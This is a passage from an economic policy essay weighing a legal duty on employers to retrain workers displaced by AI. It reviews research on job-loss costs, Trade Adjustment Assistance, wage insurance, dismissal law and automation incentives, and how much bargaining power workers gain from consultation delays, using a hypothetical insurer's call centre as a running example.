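The Las Vegas casino contracts give displaced workers a right to training, and Minnesota's bill would do the same. The value of that right depends on how much people lose when their jobs end and how much of that loss training helps them recover. Most of the evidence is about people who lost their jobs to imports, factory closures or recessions, because researchers can identify those layoffs more easily than layoffs caused by automation.

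### What a lost job costs

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, used Pennsylvania payroll records to follow people who had spent at least six years with one employer and left in the early 1980s while it was shrinking. Their earnings began to slip about three years before they left and fell sharply when they did. Five years after leaving, they were still losing about 25 percent of their old earnings. The same percentage loss would be $13,000 a year for the insurer's call worker, who earns $52,000. Her loss might be smaller, because many of the Pennsylvania workers had held well-paid industrial jobs in a depressed region.

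Displaced workers lose much more in earnings when they are laid off in a weak economy. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, studied American men who had been with their employers for at least three years before a mass layoff. Over the next 20 years, the men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings if unemployment was below 6 percent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years' earnings if it was above 8 percent.

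Displaced workers' earnings losses also vary by country. Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, applied the same method to payroll data from seven European countries. Losses were smallest in Denmark and Sweden and about three times as large in Italy, Spain and Portugal, where fewer displaced workers found another job. Losing a job at an employer that paid its workers unusually well accounted for 40 to 95 percent of the fall in wages, depending on the country.

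A course can replace outdated skills, but it cannot restore a worker's place at a generous firm. Redeployment can keep her there, which is a reason to prefer training for a vacancy in the same company. The insurer's example gives a rough yardstick for training that leads elsewhere. The course and the wages during it cost $17,000 per worker, so to repay that in five years the training has to raise her earnings by $3,400 a year, about a quarter of a $13,000 loss.

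### How Trade Adjustment Assistance worked

Trade Adjustment Assistance is the longest American attempt to retrain displaced workers. The president of the steelworkers' union proposed a program like it in 1954, and John F. Kennedy took up the idea to win support for lower tariffs, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026). The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 created the program but required workers to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. Officials approved none of the 26 applications they received in the first six years.

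The Trade Act of 1974 loosened the eligibility test and gave officials 60 days to decide. Between 1975 and 1981 they certified 1.3 million workers. Then the Reagan administration took a harder line, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in the next two years. The proof a law requires can thus determine whether a program reaches more than a few workers, and any rule limited to job losses from AI would share this problem.

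A group of three or more workers, their employer, their union or a state agency could file a petition with the Department of Labor. An investigator in Washington then asked the firm for confidential data and checked whether its sales had fallen because of imports, whether it had moved production abroad, or whether it supplied or bought from a firm affected in either way. If the investigator approved the petition, it covered everyone who lost a job at the plant in the year before the decision or the two years after it. Each worker then applied to a state office for benefits.

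| Benefit | What it provided | Participants using it in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and case management | Help with choosing a course and finding work | 95% |
| Training | Course costs, typically $7,500 a year | 51% |
| Wage insurance, from age 50 | Half the gap between old and new pay, up to $10,000 over two years | 11% |
| Job-search and relocation allowances | 90% of costs | Under 1% |

The most expensive benefit was income support during training, typically about $15,000 a year. It continued a worker's unemployment benefit at the same weekly rate, and unemployment benefits and income support together could last 130 weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023). That is more than ten times as long as the twelve-week course in the insurer's example.

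The programme was never large enough for its task. Leibenluft cites an estimate that Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006 the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse on 1 July 2022. Workers already certified could keep their benefits, but the U.S. Department of Labor can no longer accept or decide petitions. Groups kept applying, and 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers were waiting by December 2024, according to the United Steelworkers' *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024).

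### Did its trainees earn more?

For decades, most evaluators concluded that retraining did not help displaced workers. The research firm Mathematica compared recipients of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) with other jobless workers in 1981, and did so again for people laid off in the late 1980s. Both times it found little or no gain in earnings. Its third evaluation, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), became the most widely cited.

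The evaluators matched each participant with someone of a similar background who had claimed unemployment insurance but had not joined the programme, and interviewed both groups over four years. Participants earned much less at first because they were in class while the others were working. By the fourth year they had almost caught up, and by some measures were slightly ahead, but this did not make up for their earlier losses, even after counting the programme's payments to them. A companion report, *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (2013), estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, leaving out any benefit from making freer trade politically possible.

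A matched comparison is reliable only if the two groups would have done equally well without the programme. People with good job prospects have less reason to spend two years in training, so the participants may have had worse prospects in ways the data did not show.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, got around this by comparing workers whose petitions went to different investigators. Some investigators approved many more petitions than others did, and workers could not choose who handled their case. If two similar factories lay off machine operators, and one petition goes to a lenient investigator and the other to a strict one, chance partly determines which operators get help. A later difference in their earnings is then probably an effect of the programme. Hyman linked the petitions to census records on about 300,000 displaced workers, some of whom he could follow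 for ten years.

Workers who retrained gave up about $10,000 in income during training. Ten years later, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. About a third of the gain came from higher wages, and the rest from working more. In places with high unemployment, retrained workers were also more likely to change industry and move to another region.

By the tenth year, however, people who had retrained earned no more per year than people who had not. Hyman found that the gains faded only in states where training was short, and suggests that the skills in demand at the time became obsolete. The other workers may also have caught up as they gained experience in new jobs. Either way, the gains from twelve-week courses may not last, since these courses are much shorter than most of the training he studied.

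### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the difference is timing. The workers in the Mathematica study lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006. Many in the comparison group found work while the economy was still growing, but participants finished their courses during the worst recession in decades. The evaluators noted that four years might be too short to capture the full benefit and that the recession might have distorted the result.

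The studies also used different comparison groups and measured different things. Hyman's sample consists mostly of people from stand-alone manufacturing plants who earned less than $50,000 a year, so his results may not apply to better-paid workers. His method measures the effect on workers whose petitions could have been approved or denied. The Mathematica figure of minus $53,802 includes the cost of running the programme and teaching the courses, while Hyman's $50,000 is only the change in workers' earnings.

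After counting costs, Hyman estimates a more modest annual return of between 0 and 9.1 percent on the money spent. He considers this a minimum because many eligible workers never used the programme. His study has the better design because it uses chance assignment, so the programme probably did help those who trained, but the evidence does not show that it was good value for the public.

A Danish study supports the suspicion that matching makes training look less effective than it is. In *What Works for the Unemployed?*, Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen (2023) compared job seekers assigned more or less at random to caseworkers, some of whom sent far more people to courses than others. Classroom training raised employment by 25 percent two years after the job loss, mostly by helping people change occupations. Ordinary comparisons missed this gain because the people who trained had worse prospects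 to begin with. Workers whose old jobs were vulnerable to offshoring gained the most.

### Wage insurance instead of a course

The programme's wage insurance did well without providing training. If the call worker were 52 and eligible, and took a new job at $40,000, the insurance would pay half of her $12,000 drop in pay, or $6,000 a year, until she reached the $10,000 limit.

Workers qualified for wage insurance at 50, so Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who lost them just before (*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, 2024). Other rules, such as those for disability benefits, also change at 50. To remove their effect, the economists made the same comparison among workers whose petitions the government had rejected.

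Eligibility for the subsidy raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the effect disappeared after four. Over those four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 in total. They gained mostly by returning to work about three months sooner. The government got back more in taxes and saved benefits than it paid out.

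Everyone in the comparison could use the programme's courses and income support, so the $18,000 is the gain from adding wage insurance to an offer of retraining. An earlier study of Virginia, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), suggested that wage insurance and training may have similar long-run effects. Wage insurance did not make people more likely to change industries, though, so it may help less if AI shrinks demand for a whole occupation.

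### What randomized trials found

Researchers have used lotteries to test other American training programmes, which removes most doubts about the comparison group. The largest trial covered services under the Workforce Investment Act, then the main federal training law. Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017), in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, reported on about 35,000 people in 28 areas. One group got only basic help, such as job listings. A second also got one-to-one help from staff, and a third could get money for training as well.

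In a randomized trial, one-to-one help raised earnings, but the offer of training money did not raise them further over 30 months. Many people without access to that money found courses elsewhere, so the trial is a good test of what the government's spending achieved but a weaker test of training itself. *Does Federally Funded Job Training Work?* (Andersson, Holzer and colleagues, 2024), a non-randomized study, found moderate gains for disadvantaged adults in two states but, consistent with the trial, none for people who had lost established jobs.

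Training aimed at particular industries has done much better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomized trials of programmes that prepared low-wage workers for industries with good jobs, such as health care and information technology. After training, participants earned 12 to 34 percent more than similar people excluded by lottery, mainly because they got better-paid jobs. The gains lasted for years.

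These programmes talk to employers about the skills they need, prepare people for certificates that employers recognize and help with obstacles such as childcare. They also screen applicants and turn many away. An employer with a duty to retrain could copy everything except the screening, because it would have to offer a place to each displaced worker, including those unlikely to finish. Most people in these trials were also trying to get their first good job, and raising low pay by 12 percent is different from restoring the pay of someone who has just lost a good job.

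### Trainees from jobs exposed to AI

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, asked whether the current federal programme works for people whose old occupations AI could partly take over. Many had been customer-service representatives, cashiers or office clerks, much like the insurer's call staff. The economists matched about 108,000 trainees with people from similar occupations who had received only help finding a job.

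After the programme, trainees from the more exposed half of occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than the workers they were matched with, a gain of roughly 14 percent. That is almost $5,900 a year, well above the $3,400 yardstick. Workers from less exposed occupations gained more. Trainees who were aiming for another highly exposed job gained only $1,039 a quarter, 29 percent less than the average for exposed workers.

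In a revised version with data up to 2024, the gain for exposed workers rises from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues attribute this mainly to workers moving into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to courses that teach people to work with AI.

The 2025 study follows people for only three quarters after the programme, so it cannot show whether the gains fade as they did under Trade Adjustment Assistance. Matching may also have missed differences in motivation, since trainees chose to take a course and persuaded a caseworker to approve it. The gains come mostly from years when employers were very short of staff, which may be why the randomized trial, run while unemployment was high, found none.

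Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, are more pessimistic. They examined 23 million records from the same programme between 2017 and 2023 and scored each participant on changes in pay and in how routine their work was. About 27 percent of participants returned to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry. Those who did better mostly earned more in similarly routine work.

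However, only about 5 percent of those participants received any training. The records mostly show what happens to people who get help with a job search, so they are better evidence of how little the United States retrains workers than of the effects of retraining. They also have no comparison group and leave out people who found no work, and Jacobs and Canedy expect this to make the results look too good. Jacobs and Canedy also acknowledge that routine work is a poor guide to AI exposure. A worker who moved from a warehouse to an office could count as a success while becoming easier for a language model to replace.

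### Is it better to train people before dismissing them?

A duty to retrain usually applies while the worker still has her job, whereas the American programmes above mostly helped people who had already lost theirs. Training first helps her because she keeps her wage during the course and applies for her next job while still employed.

No trial seems to have compared the two approaches directly. *Technological and Organizational Change and the Careers of Workers* (Battisti, Dustmann and Schönberg, 2023) found that German firms cut routine jobs after bringing in new technology, but the workers in those jobs were no more likely than others to end up out of work, and their wages grew as fast. The firms had trained many of them for more demanding jobs. But workers over about 55 were more likely to leave work for good.

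This is the best evidence that employers can retrain workers whose tasks they automate. But these firms chose to retrain them, operated in a country with strong works councils and dismissal law, and presumably had better jobs to offer.

Results from the Netherlands are less reassuring. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues followed employees after their firms made unusually large investments in automation. These employees became more likely to leave, and over five years they lost about a tenth of one year's pay on average, mostly through time out of work. Older workers lost more. The average loss was small compared with losses from mass layoffs, perhaps because automation rarely displaced a whole plant's workers at once.

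Employers can also pay for training without providing it. When Austria's state-owned steel industry cut thousands of jobs in the late 1980s, it set up a foundation that gave dismissed workers long courses and career advice. The firms, the unemployment insurance system, the workers who kept their jobs and the trainees helped fund it. Winter-Ebmer (2006), in *Coping with a Structural Crisis*, found that participants earned higher wages and worked more for at least five years afterwards.

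In Sweden, employers and unions run job-security councils, funded by a charge on employers' payrolls. Advisers start working with people as soon as they receive notice. *Back to Work: Sweden* (OECD, 2015) reported that more than 85 percent of displaced Swedes found a new job within a year, a higher share than in the other countries it compared. That figure covers all displaced workers and has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the councils contribute. The councils provide more coaching than training, which fits the results of the American trial, where one-to-one help worked and training money did not.

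In the American records, employer-led programmes had the best outcomes, especially apprenticeships. But apprentices are trained by a new employer that chose them and wants to keep them, not by the firm that displaced them. Less than 1 percent of Trade Adjustment Assistance participants trained on the job, which suggests that firms willing to train displaced workers this way are hard to find.

The evidence is therefore stronger for early help and money from the old employer than for having that employer do the teaching. The 25 call workers the insurer has no vacancies for would probably do better with advice during their notice period and a place on a course that another employer helped design.

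### If AI also takes the next job

Past retraining worked mainly by moving people out of shrinking occupations and into growing ones. Between 2001 and 2007, the most common target jobs for trainees under Trade Adjustment Assistance included computer operator, office clerk and transcribing-machine operator. Office clerks are now among the most exposed workers in the 2025 study, and software can do most transcription. Moving from a factory into one of these jobs was sensible, but the advantage was temporary, which may partly explain the fading gains in Hyman's data.

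Trainees can still aim for work that AI does badly, and the recent gains came mostly from doing so. But Hyman, Lahey and colleagues sorted occupations mainly with a measure from 2017, before tools like ChatGPT existed, so an occupation that looked safe by that measure may not be safe today. Many of the remaining jobs also pay poorly. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40 percent of participants in the federal programme end up in low-paid support roles such as nursing assistant. A job like that would put the call worker back in work, but for less than her $52,000 salary.

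The results also come from small numbers of trainees entering a large labour market. If AI displaced people in many occupations at once, they would compete with one another for jobs, as in Levy Yeyati's model. In France, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, used a lottery to vary how many young job seekers in each area got intensive help. Part of the gain for those who got help came at the expense of those who did not, especially where jobs were scarce. If this held for retraining too, the measured gains per trainee would overstate what a national duty to retrain could achieve.

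Entry-level hiring is already weakening in occupations exposed to AI. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations, according to research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported by Work Shift, a news site on education and jobs. The gap was 13 percent a year earlier. Experts disagree about how much of it AI caused. But people who retrain usually start near the bottom of their new occupation, so they would need these missing junior jobs.

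Some displaced workers would need little help finding new jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* presents an index of how well placed people in each occupation are to change jobs. Of the 34.7 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 23.9 million score above the median on this index. About 3.3 million are highly exposed and poorly placed to change jobs. If firms had to give all highly exposed workers the same retraining, much of the money would go to people who could find work without it.

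Choosing how long to train becomes harder as AI improves. The benefits of longer courses lasted better under Trade Adjustment Assistance, but a worker who starts a two-year course now has to guess which jobs will still need people when she finishes. A twelve-week course carries less of that risk, and she can take another one later if someone will pay for it.

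## Would a duty slow the adoption of AI?

In economic theory, a duty to retrain could either slow automation, as employers predict, or speed it up. A duty adds cost and delay, which discourage investment. But rules that make staff harder to dismiss also make them more expensive to employ, which gives firms a reason to buy machines instead of hiring, and to train the staff they already have.

Most of the evidence comes from laws that protect workers against dismissal for any reason. These laws cost a firm money whenever it has to shrink, and the firm can avoid that cost in future by employing fewer people. A duty that applied only to automation would cost the insurer nothing unless it replaced its call staff, so it would work more like the tax on automation discussed earlier. Studies of dismissal law may therefore understate how much such a duty would slow adoption.

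### Which projects would it stop?

Retraining costs the insurer $17,000 per worker. If its AI system costs $12,000 a year for each worker it replaces, the insurer saves $40,000 a year per job and recovers the retraining bill in about five months. If the system costs $45,000, the insurer saves only $7,000 a year and takes almost two and a half years to recover the bill. A cautious insurer might keep its staff and wait for a cheaper system. If the price halved the next year, the insurer would recover the bill in about seven months.

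A duty of this size would mostly delay projects that save little. These projects use what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies", which displace workers without making firms much more productive. Society therefore loses little if they arrive late.

A larger or less predictable cost would also stop more profitable projects. If the insurer expected to pay each worker a year's wages during a lawsuit, as a German employer might, even a saving of $40,000 a year per job would take 16 months to cover the $52,000 cost. By contrast, each month of delay would cost the insurer about $133,000 in lost savings, so the month or two that a French consultation normally takes would cost less than the $680,000 for retraining.

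### Dismissal law and machines

Between 1973 and 1995, judges in some American states adopted a "good faith" exception to the rule that employers can dismiss anyone at any time. The exception exposed firms to lawsuits if they dismissed people without just cause. Economists therefore have something close to an experiment, because they can compare firms in those states with firms elsewhere, before and after the rulings.

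Bena, Ortiz-Molina and Simintzi (2019), in *Shielding Firm Value*, used patents to do this, starting from John Hicks's 1932 idea that firms look for labour-saving inventions when labour becomes more expensive. They measured process innovation by counting patent claims that describe a cheaper or better way to make something. After a state adopted the exception, its firms increased process innovation by 6.1 to 8.9 percent relative to firms in other states. The increase took four years to become clear and was larger in industries where wages were a bigger share of costs. Other kinds of patent hardly changed.

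Firms with a record of innovation then cut jobs, bought more equipment and kept their profits. Less innovative firms adjusted little and lost market value. Process innovation also rose at firms whose leading inventors mostly worked in other states, where the ruling did not protect them, which suggests that the increase did not come only from inventors working harder once their own jobs were safer. Bena and colleagues warn that stronger protection could speed up automation and make job losses permanent.

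Other studies suggest that the gains went mainly to strong firms. *Penalizing Underdogs* reports that after the same rulings, firms lagging behind their competitors produced fewer and less important patents, because radical innovations require big changes in staff. In 2007 David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler found that dismissal protection was associated with more capital per worker, such as machinery, but probably also with lower productivity.

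European governments later changed the law in the opposite direction. *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption* (Manera and Uccioli, 2024) studies reforms between 2000 and 2016 that sharply reduced protection for temporary workers. Among innovative firms, the share that introduced new products rose 15 percent from its earlier level, while the share that specialised in new processes fell 35 percent. This fits the American result, because firms that could easily shed temporary staff had less reason to look for ways to do without them.

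### Robots and hold-up

Strong workers can also encourage automation through hold-up. Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, models a firm that buys its equipment first and bargains over wages afterwards. The wage is

w = β[pf(k) − rk(1 − σ)]

Here pf(k) is the value of what a worker produces with capital k, rk is the cost of that capital, σ is the share of this cost that the firm loses if production stops, and β is the workers' bargaining power, between 0 and 1. Suppose output is worth 100, the capital costs 40 and β is one half. If the firm could get all its money back on the equipment, the wage would be 30 and the firm would keep 30. If the equipment were worthless elsewhere, the wage would rise to 50 and the firm would keep only 10. Because a firm doesn't have to share the output of a robot that needs no worker, the model predicts more robots where workers have strong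 bargaining power and equipment is hard to resell, and less investment in equipment that still needs people.

Presidente finds, in data from 53 countries between 1993 and 2013, that countries with stronger unions and labour rights installed more robots, especially in industries such as car-making, where much of the equipment has no other use. He cautions that the link is not necessarily causal. Japan fits the pattern poorly, because its carmakers used about as many robots per employee as France's, although union agreements cover almost all French workers and well under a fifth of Japanese ones.

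*Robots and Labor Regulation* (Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto, 2022) studied dismissal law in 19 Western countries between 2006 and 2016 and found that, overall, countries with stricter law adopted fewer robots. This may be because firms that cannot easily cut staff in a downturn consider any investment riskier. But strict law was more favourable to robots in capital-intensive industries, which is consistent with Presidente's model. The results held only for rules that limit a firm's grounds for dismissal, not for procedural rules. On this evidence, a duty to redeploy workers before dismissing them might affect adoption more than extra paperwork, which would have little effect.

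The hold-up argument is weaker for AI software than for robots. A carmaker that has paid for a press line can lose a lot of money if a strike idles it. An insurer's call centre needs little more than desks and phones, and the insurer can rent its AI system by the month. Its call staff can't idle much expensive equipment by striking, so the insurer has less reason to automate to protect itself from strikes.

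### Do workers' representatives slow technology down?

Consultation may slow adoption because it takes time and worker representatives may demand a share of the gains from new technology. Representatives may also help the technology work by passing on information and arranging training. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, compared more than 20,000 European workplaces in a 2019 survey. Those with a union or works council were more likely to use robots and advanced digital tools, such as software that analyses production data. Representatives' influence over training, working time and the organisation of work accounted for this link. Past strikes did not, so employers were probably not automating to escape a hostile workforce.

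Workplaces with representatives may differ from others in other ways, so Belloc and colleagues also used an Italian law that lets workers set up a representative body once a firm has more than 15 employees. Firms just above and just below that size are otherwise much alike. Representation raised the share of firms that acquired advanced digital tools by 6 percentage points but had no clear effect on robots. Firms with representation also provided more training, and their hiring and departures did not change. The results depend partly on how the economists set up the comparison, and firms with about 15 employees are a poor guide to an insurer with 600.

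Evidence from Germany is less favourable to councils. According to a summary by Belloc and colleagues, Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) found that plants with works councils used somewhat fewer digital technologies. The pattern reversed in plants where many people did physically demanding work, presumably because machines could spare them some strain. The study compared plants at one point in time, so it cannot show that the councils caused the difference.

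Giving workers seats on the company's board does not seem to deter investment. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 German reform that ended the requirement for worker seats at many newly founded companies but kept it for older ones. They found that the seats left wages unchanged and increased investment in buildings and equipment. By contrast, Bradley, Kim and Tian found in 2017 that American firms innovated less after their workers unionised. Bena and colleagues attribute this to hold-up, where workers can demand a share of the returns once the firm has invested. What workers' representatives can demand probably matters more than whether the firm has to consult them.

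### Has German law held back AI?

Germany has strict dismissal law and strong works councils, yet its firms have adopted AI quickly. *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben* (Friedrich and Kagerl, 2026) found that the share of establishments using generative AI rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 24 percent in 2025.

For *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026) surveyed 440 German companies with at least 50 employees, all of which had works councils. In 2025, 62 percent used at least one AI application in regular operations, up from 50 percent in a similar survey a year earlier. Part of this rise may reflect a change in the sample, because growth was slower in most areas among the 160 companies that took part in both years. The number with a company agreement specifically on AI rose from 4 to 31, so bargaining over AI increased along with its use.

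The survey has no comparison group of firms without councils, so it cannot show how fast AI would have spread without them. It does show how firms with councils use the time AI saves. The table gives the answers of managers whose companies use AI and report productivity gains.

| Use of the gains | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Improving products and reducing errors | 82% |
| Cutting overtime | 70% |
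| Creating more challenging jobs | 68% |
| Reducing the intensity of work | 47% |
| Reducing staff | 40% |

A duty to retrain would apply to only some of the companies in the last row, since a company can reduce its staff without dismissing anyone.

Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, ran an experiment on employers' plans. Between November 2024 and April 2025 they surveyed German tax advisers, whose firms do mostly the kind of office work that AI does well. They asked the advisers what share of each job a computer could already do. Then they showed a random three-quarters of the advisers expert estimates, which ranged from 57 percent for auditors to 100 percent for tax clerks.

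Most employers had guessed too low and raised their estimates. They also expected higher profits and planned more training, but barely changed their wage plans. Their hiring and dismissal plans stayed the same, as did the number of vacancies they actually advertised. Tax firms had been short of clerks for years, so they had little reason to cut jobs. Employers in a less busy trade might react differently.

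Firms in the survey that already used AI regularly planned fewer dismissals than other firms, but they also planned fewer hires, which is worrying for people looking for work. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect where dismissal is expensive and AI lets existing staff do more.

Brüll and colleagues report that Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out effects on pay or hours larger than 2 percent in Denmark two years after ChatGPT's release. The tools are much better now, so the finding is weak evidence about the next few years.

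### Ways around the duty

A firm that wants to automate without retraining anyone has several options. The table sets them out for the insurer.

| What the insurer does | Why the duty may not apply | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stops replacing people who leave | It dismisses nobody | Counting posts it cuts as well as dismissals |
| Fills vacancies with agency staff | Another firm employs them | Counting agency workers and contractors |
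| Sends the calls abroad | People take over the work, not a machine | Covering every redundancy |
| Blames falling demand | Automation is not the stated cause | Covering every redundancy |
| Dismisses a few people at a time | Each cut is below the threshold | Adding up cuts over a year |

The insurer could wait for its call staff to leave instead of retraining them, but it would have to keep paying those who stayed. If half of the staff left each year, the team would shrink to ten in two years. The average worker would still stay for another 17 months, and the insurer would pay her about $75,000 for work that the system could do. Retraining and then dismissing her would cost $17,000, so a duty at this price gives the insurer little reason to wait once the system works.

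Planning ahead is much cheaper. If the insurer stops hiring permanent staff two years before the system is ready and fills the gaps with agency workers, it will have only ten of its own employees on the phones when it switches over. The retraining bill falls from $680,000 to $170,000, and the 30 agency workers get no retraining.

American firms seem to have reacted this way to tougher dismissal rules. Traverso and colleagues cite research by Autor and co-authors which found that wrongful-discharge laws cut local employment by up to 1.7 percentage points and contributed to outsourcing. Firms can also choose between machines and foreign workers. Bena and Simintzi found in 2019 that large American multinationals developed fewer cost-saving processes when cheap foreign labour became easier to use. Conversely, a duty that made automation more expensive might push the insurer to send its calls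 abroad. The foreign contractor could then automate them without owing the 40 anything.

The easiest way for firms to avoid a duty is not to name AI as the reason for job cuts. More than 160 companies left the automation checkbox on New York's layoff notices unticked in just over a year, according to the National Law Review. Giella reports that Connecticut's disclosure rule took effect in October 2026 and that California's will follow in July 2027, so New York has the longest record.

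New York generally requires notice only for layoffs of at least 25 people, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025), so some smaller cuts are never reported on the state's form. In July 2026, for example, a nurses' union said that a Bronx hospital had replaced 12 nurses with AI, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026).

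The reasons employers give for dismissals depend on which reasons the law accepts. The furnace maker in Bilbao blamed AI for a dismissal it wanted for other reasons, because Spanish law accepts technical change as a ground. In China, where courts have rejected that ground, a firm is better off finding another reason or settling privately. A settlement like the one the subtitle translator in Guangdong negotiated leaves no court record.

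Requiring employers to prove that automation did not cause a redundancy would help, but courts would then have to examine the cause of every redundancy. Covering every redundancy, as France and Germany do, would avoid this, but firms would have to pay for retraining even when they are short of money. Even then, companies may look for legal ways out. mind's *Germany* describes a study for the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation that documents the steady decline of codetermination and the methods companies use to limit it.

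### Firms that never hired anyone

A new firm would have no workers to displace, so an insurer that opened next year with AI answering its phones would owe no training. If it took customers from an older insurer, that insurer could truthfully blame its layoffs on lost business. Friedrich and Kagerl found that generative AI was most common in large and in young establishments, so such competition is a realistic threat.

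A one-off bill of $680,000 would probably not decide the competition between two insurers, since only 40 of the older one's 600 employees answer calls. A retraining bill would be much more serious for a translation agency or a bookkeeping firm, where AI might take over most of the jobs at once. Such a firm could face its largest bill just as its customers were leaving for a competitor that had never employed translators or bookkeepers.

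Employees can also bring in AI themselves. More than half of German employees already use it at work, mostly without their employer having introduced it, according to ZEW's *Employees Use AI*. If each of the 40 call workers handled 15 percent more calls with a chatbot they had found themselves, 35 people could do the work. The insurer could then leave five posts empty, and a duty triggered by introducing an AI system would not apply.

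### Who would the duty miss?

People who have not yet been hired would be the largest group outside the duty. Wolfgang Dauth and co-authors studied German workers as industrial robots spread after the mid-1990s. Workers already employed in the affected industries were more likely to stay with their employers, often in new tasks, while manufacturing jobs fell because firms hired fewer young people. Belloc and colleagues report that robots displaced fewer workers where unions were strong, because firms retrained people and reorganised their tasks. German industry adopted the robots with few layoffs, so a duty to retrain would rarely have applied.

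The same may be happening with AI. The 19 percent gap in young Americans' employment in occupations exposed to AI, and the German tax firms that plan fewer hires, suggest that employers are adjusting by hiring fewer people. If so, a duty to retrain existing workers would miss most of the damage even if every firm obeyed it.

A duty could also discourage hiring. If the insurer thinks there is an even chance that it will automate a new recruit's job while she is there, hiring her carries an expected cost of $8,500, about 16 percent of her first year's salary. The insurer might use an agency worker or leave the post empty instead. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by making the duty grow with years of service, as severance does in the Las Vegas casino contracts. Hiring would then cost little extra, but recruits would not be well protected if AI took over their jobs in the first year or two.

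Redeployment harms outsiders more directly. If the insurer must offer its 15 vacancies to the call staff first, 15 outside applicants have to look elsewhere. This may still be fair, because someone who loses a long-held job often loses a large part of her pay for years, while an applicant may soon find another opening. But it becomes less fair when many firms do the same at once, closing entry-level posts to beginners across a whole occupation.

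TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, defends job security in *Employment Protection Legislation* (2026). It argues that long tenure encourages firms to invest in their workers' skills, and that high staff turnover may hinder the use of technologies that people have to learn through experience. This argument fits the evidence on firms that train and keep their staff, but job security does little for a school-leaver whom no firm has hired.

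Unions can also bargain for non-members. Hyundai's union obtained a promise of 500 new technical hires, which does more for young job seekers than a right to retraining would. But unions answer to their current members, and a legal duty to retrain existing employees would also favor people who already have jobs.

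## Would a duty give workers more bargaining power?

Bargaining power depends on what each side loses if the talks fail. The insurer's 40 call workers have almost no bargaining power today because the insurer loses nothing by ignoring them. A legal duty can change this, even if the insurer keeps the final decision, as long as the duty means the insurer loses something by ignoring the workers.

### What is a delay worth?

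Suppose a system would save a firm 100 a year, but the firm must consult its workers' representatives for six months before switching it on, unless they agree to end the talks sooner. Waiting the full six months would lose the firm 50 in savings, so it would pay up to 50 for the representatives to agree on the first day. An even split would give the workers 25, perhaps as severance or training, even though the firm could have gone ahead after six months without their agreement.

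Workers also give up something by settling early, because the delay would have kept them in their jobs. Let v be what those extra months are worth to them, beyond what they could earn elsewhere. If S is the yearly saving, T the delay in years and β the workers' share of the gain from settling, they receive

v + β(ST − v)

If the extra months are worth 10 to workers (v = 10) and the two sides split the gain evenly, workers get 10 + ½ × (50 − 10) = 30. The simpler figure of 25 holds only if the extra months are worth nothing to them.

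If the insurer's AI system saves $40,000 a year per job after its own costs, a two-month consultation like France's would cost the insurer about $267,000 in lost savings. Half of that is about $3,300 per call worker, or a little over three weeks' pay. For a six-month delay, half would be $10,000 per worker.

These sums depend on what happens to a firm that ignores the duty.

| If the firm ignores the duty | Firm's loss | Workers' half |
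|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 0 | 0 |
| It pays a fine of 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| A court stops the system for six months | 50 | 25 |
| A court stops it for six months after the firm has dismissed its staff, and rehiring them costs 30 | 80 | 40 |

If the fine is only 5, the firm can pay it and start at once, so it will never offer the workers more than 5. An injunction removes that option, which is why the French suspensions matter more than the fines attached to them. Even the risk of an injunction gives workers some bargaining power. If the firm thinks a court has a one-in-five chance of stopping the system for six months, its expected loss is 10, and an even split gives the workers 5.

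A firm can reduce the workers' leverage by planning ahead, though this also gives them earlier warning. If the firm opens the consultation four months before the system is ready, only two months of delay remain, and the workers' half falls to about 8.

### The hold-up objection

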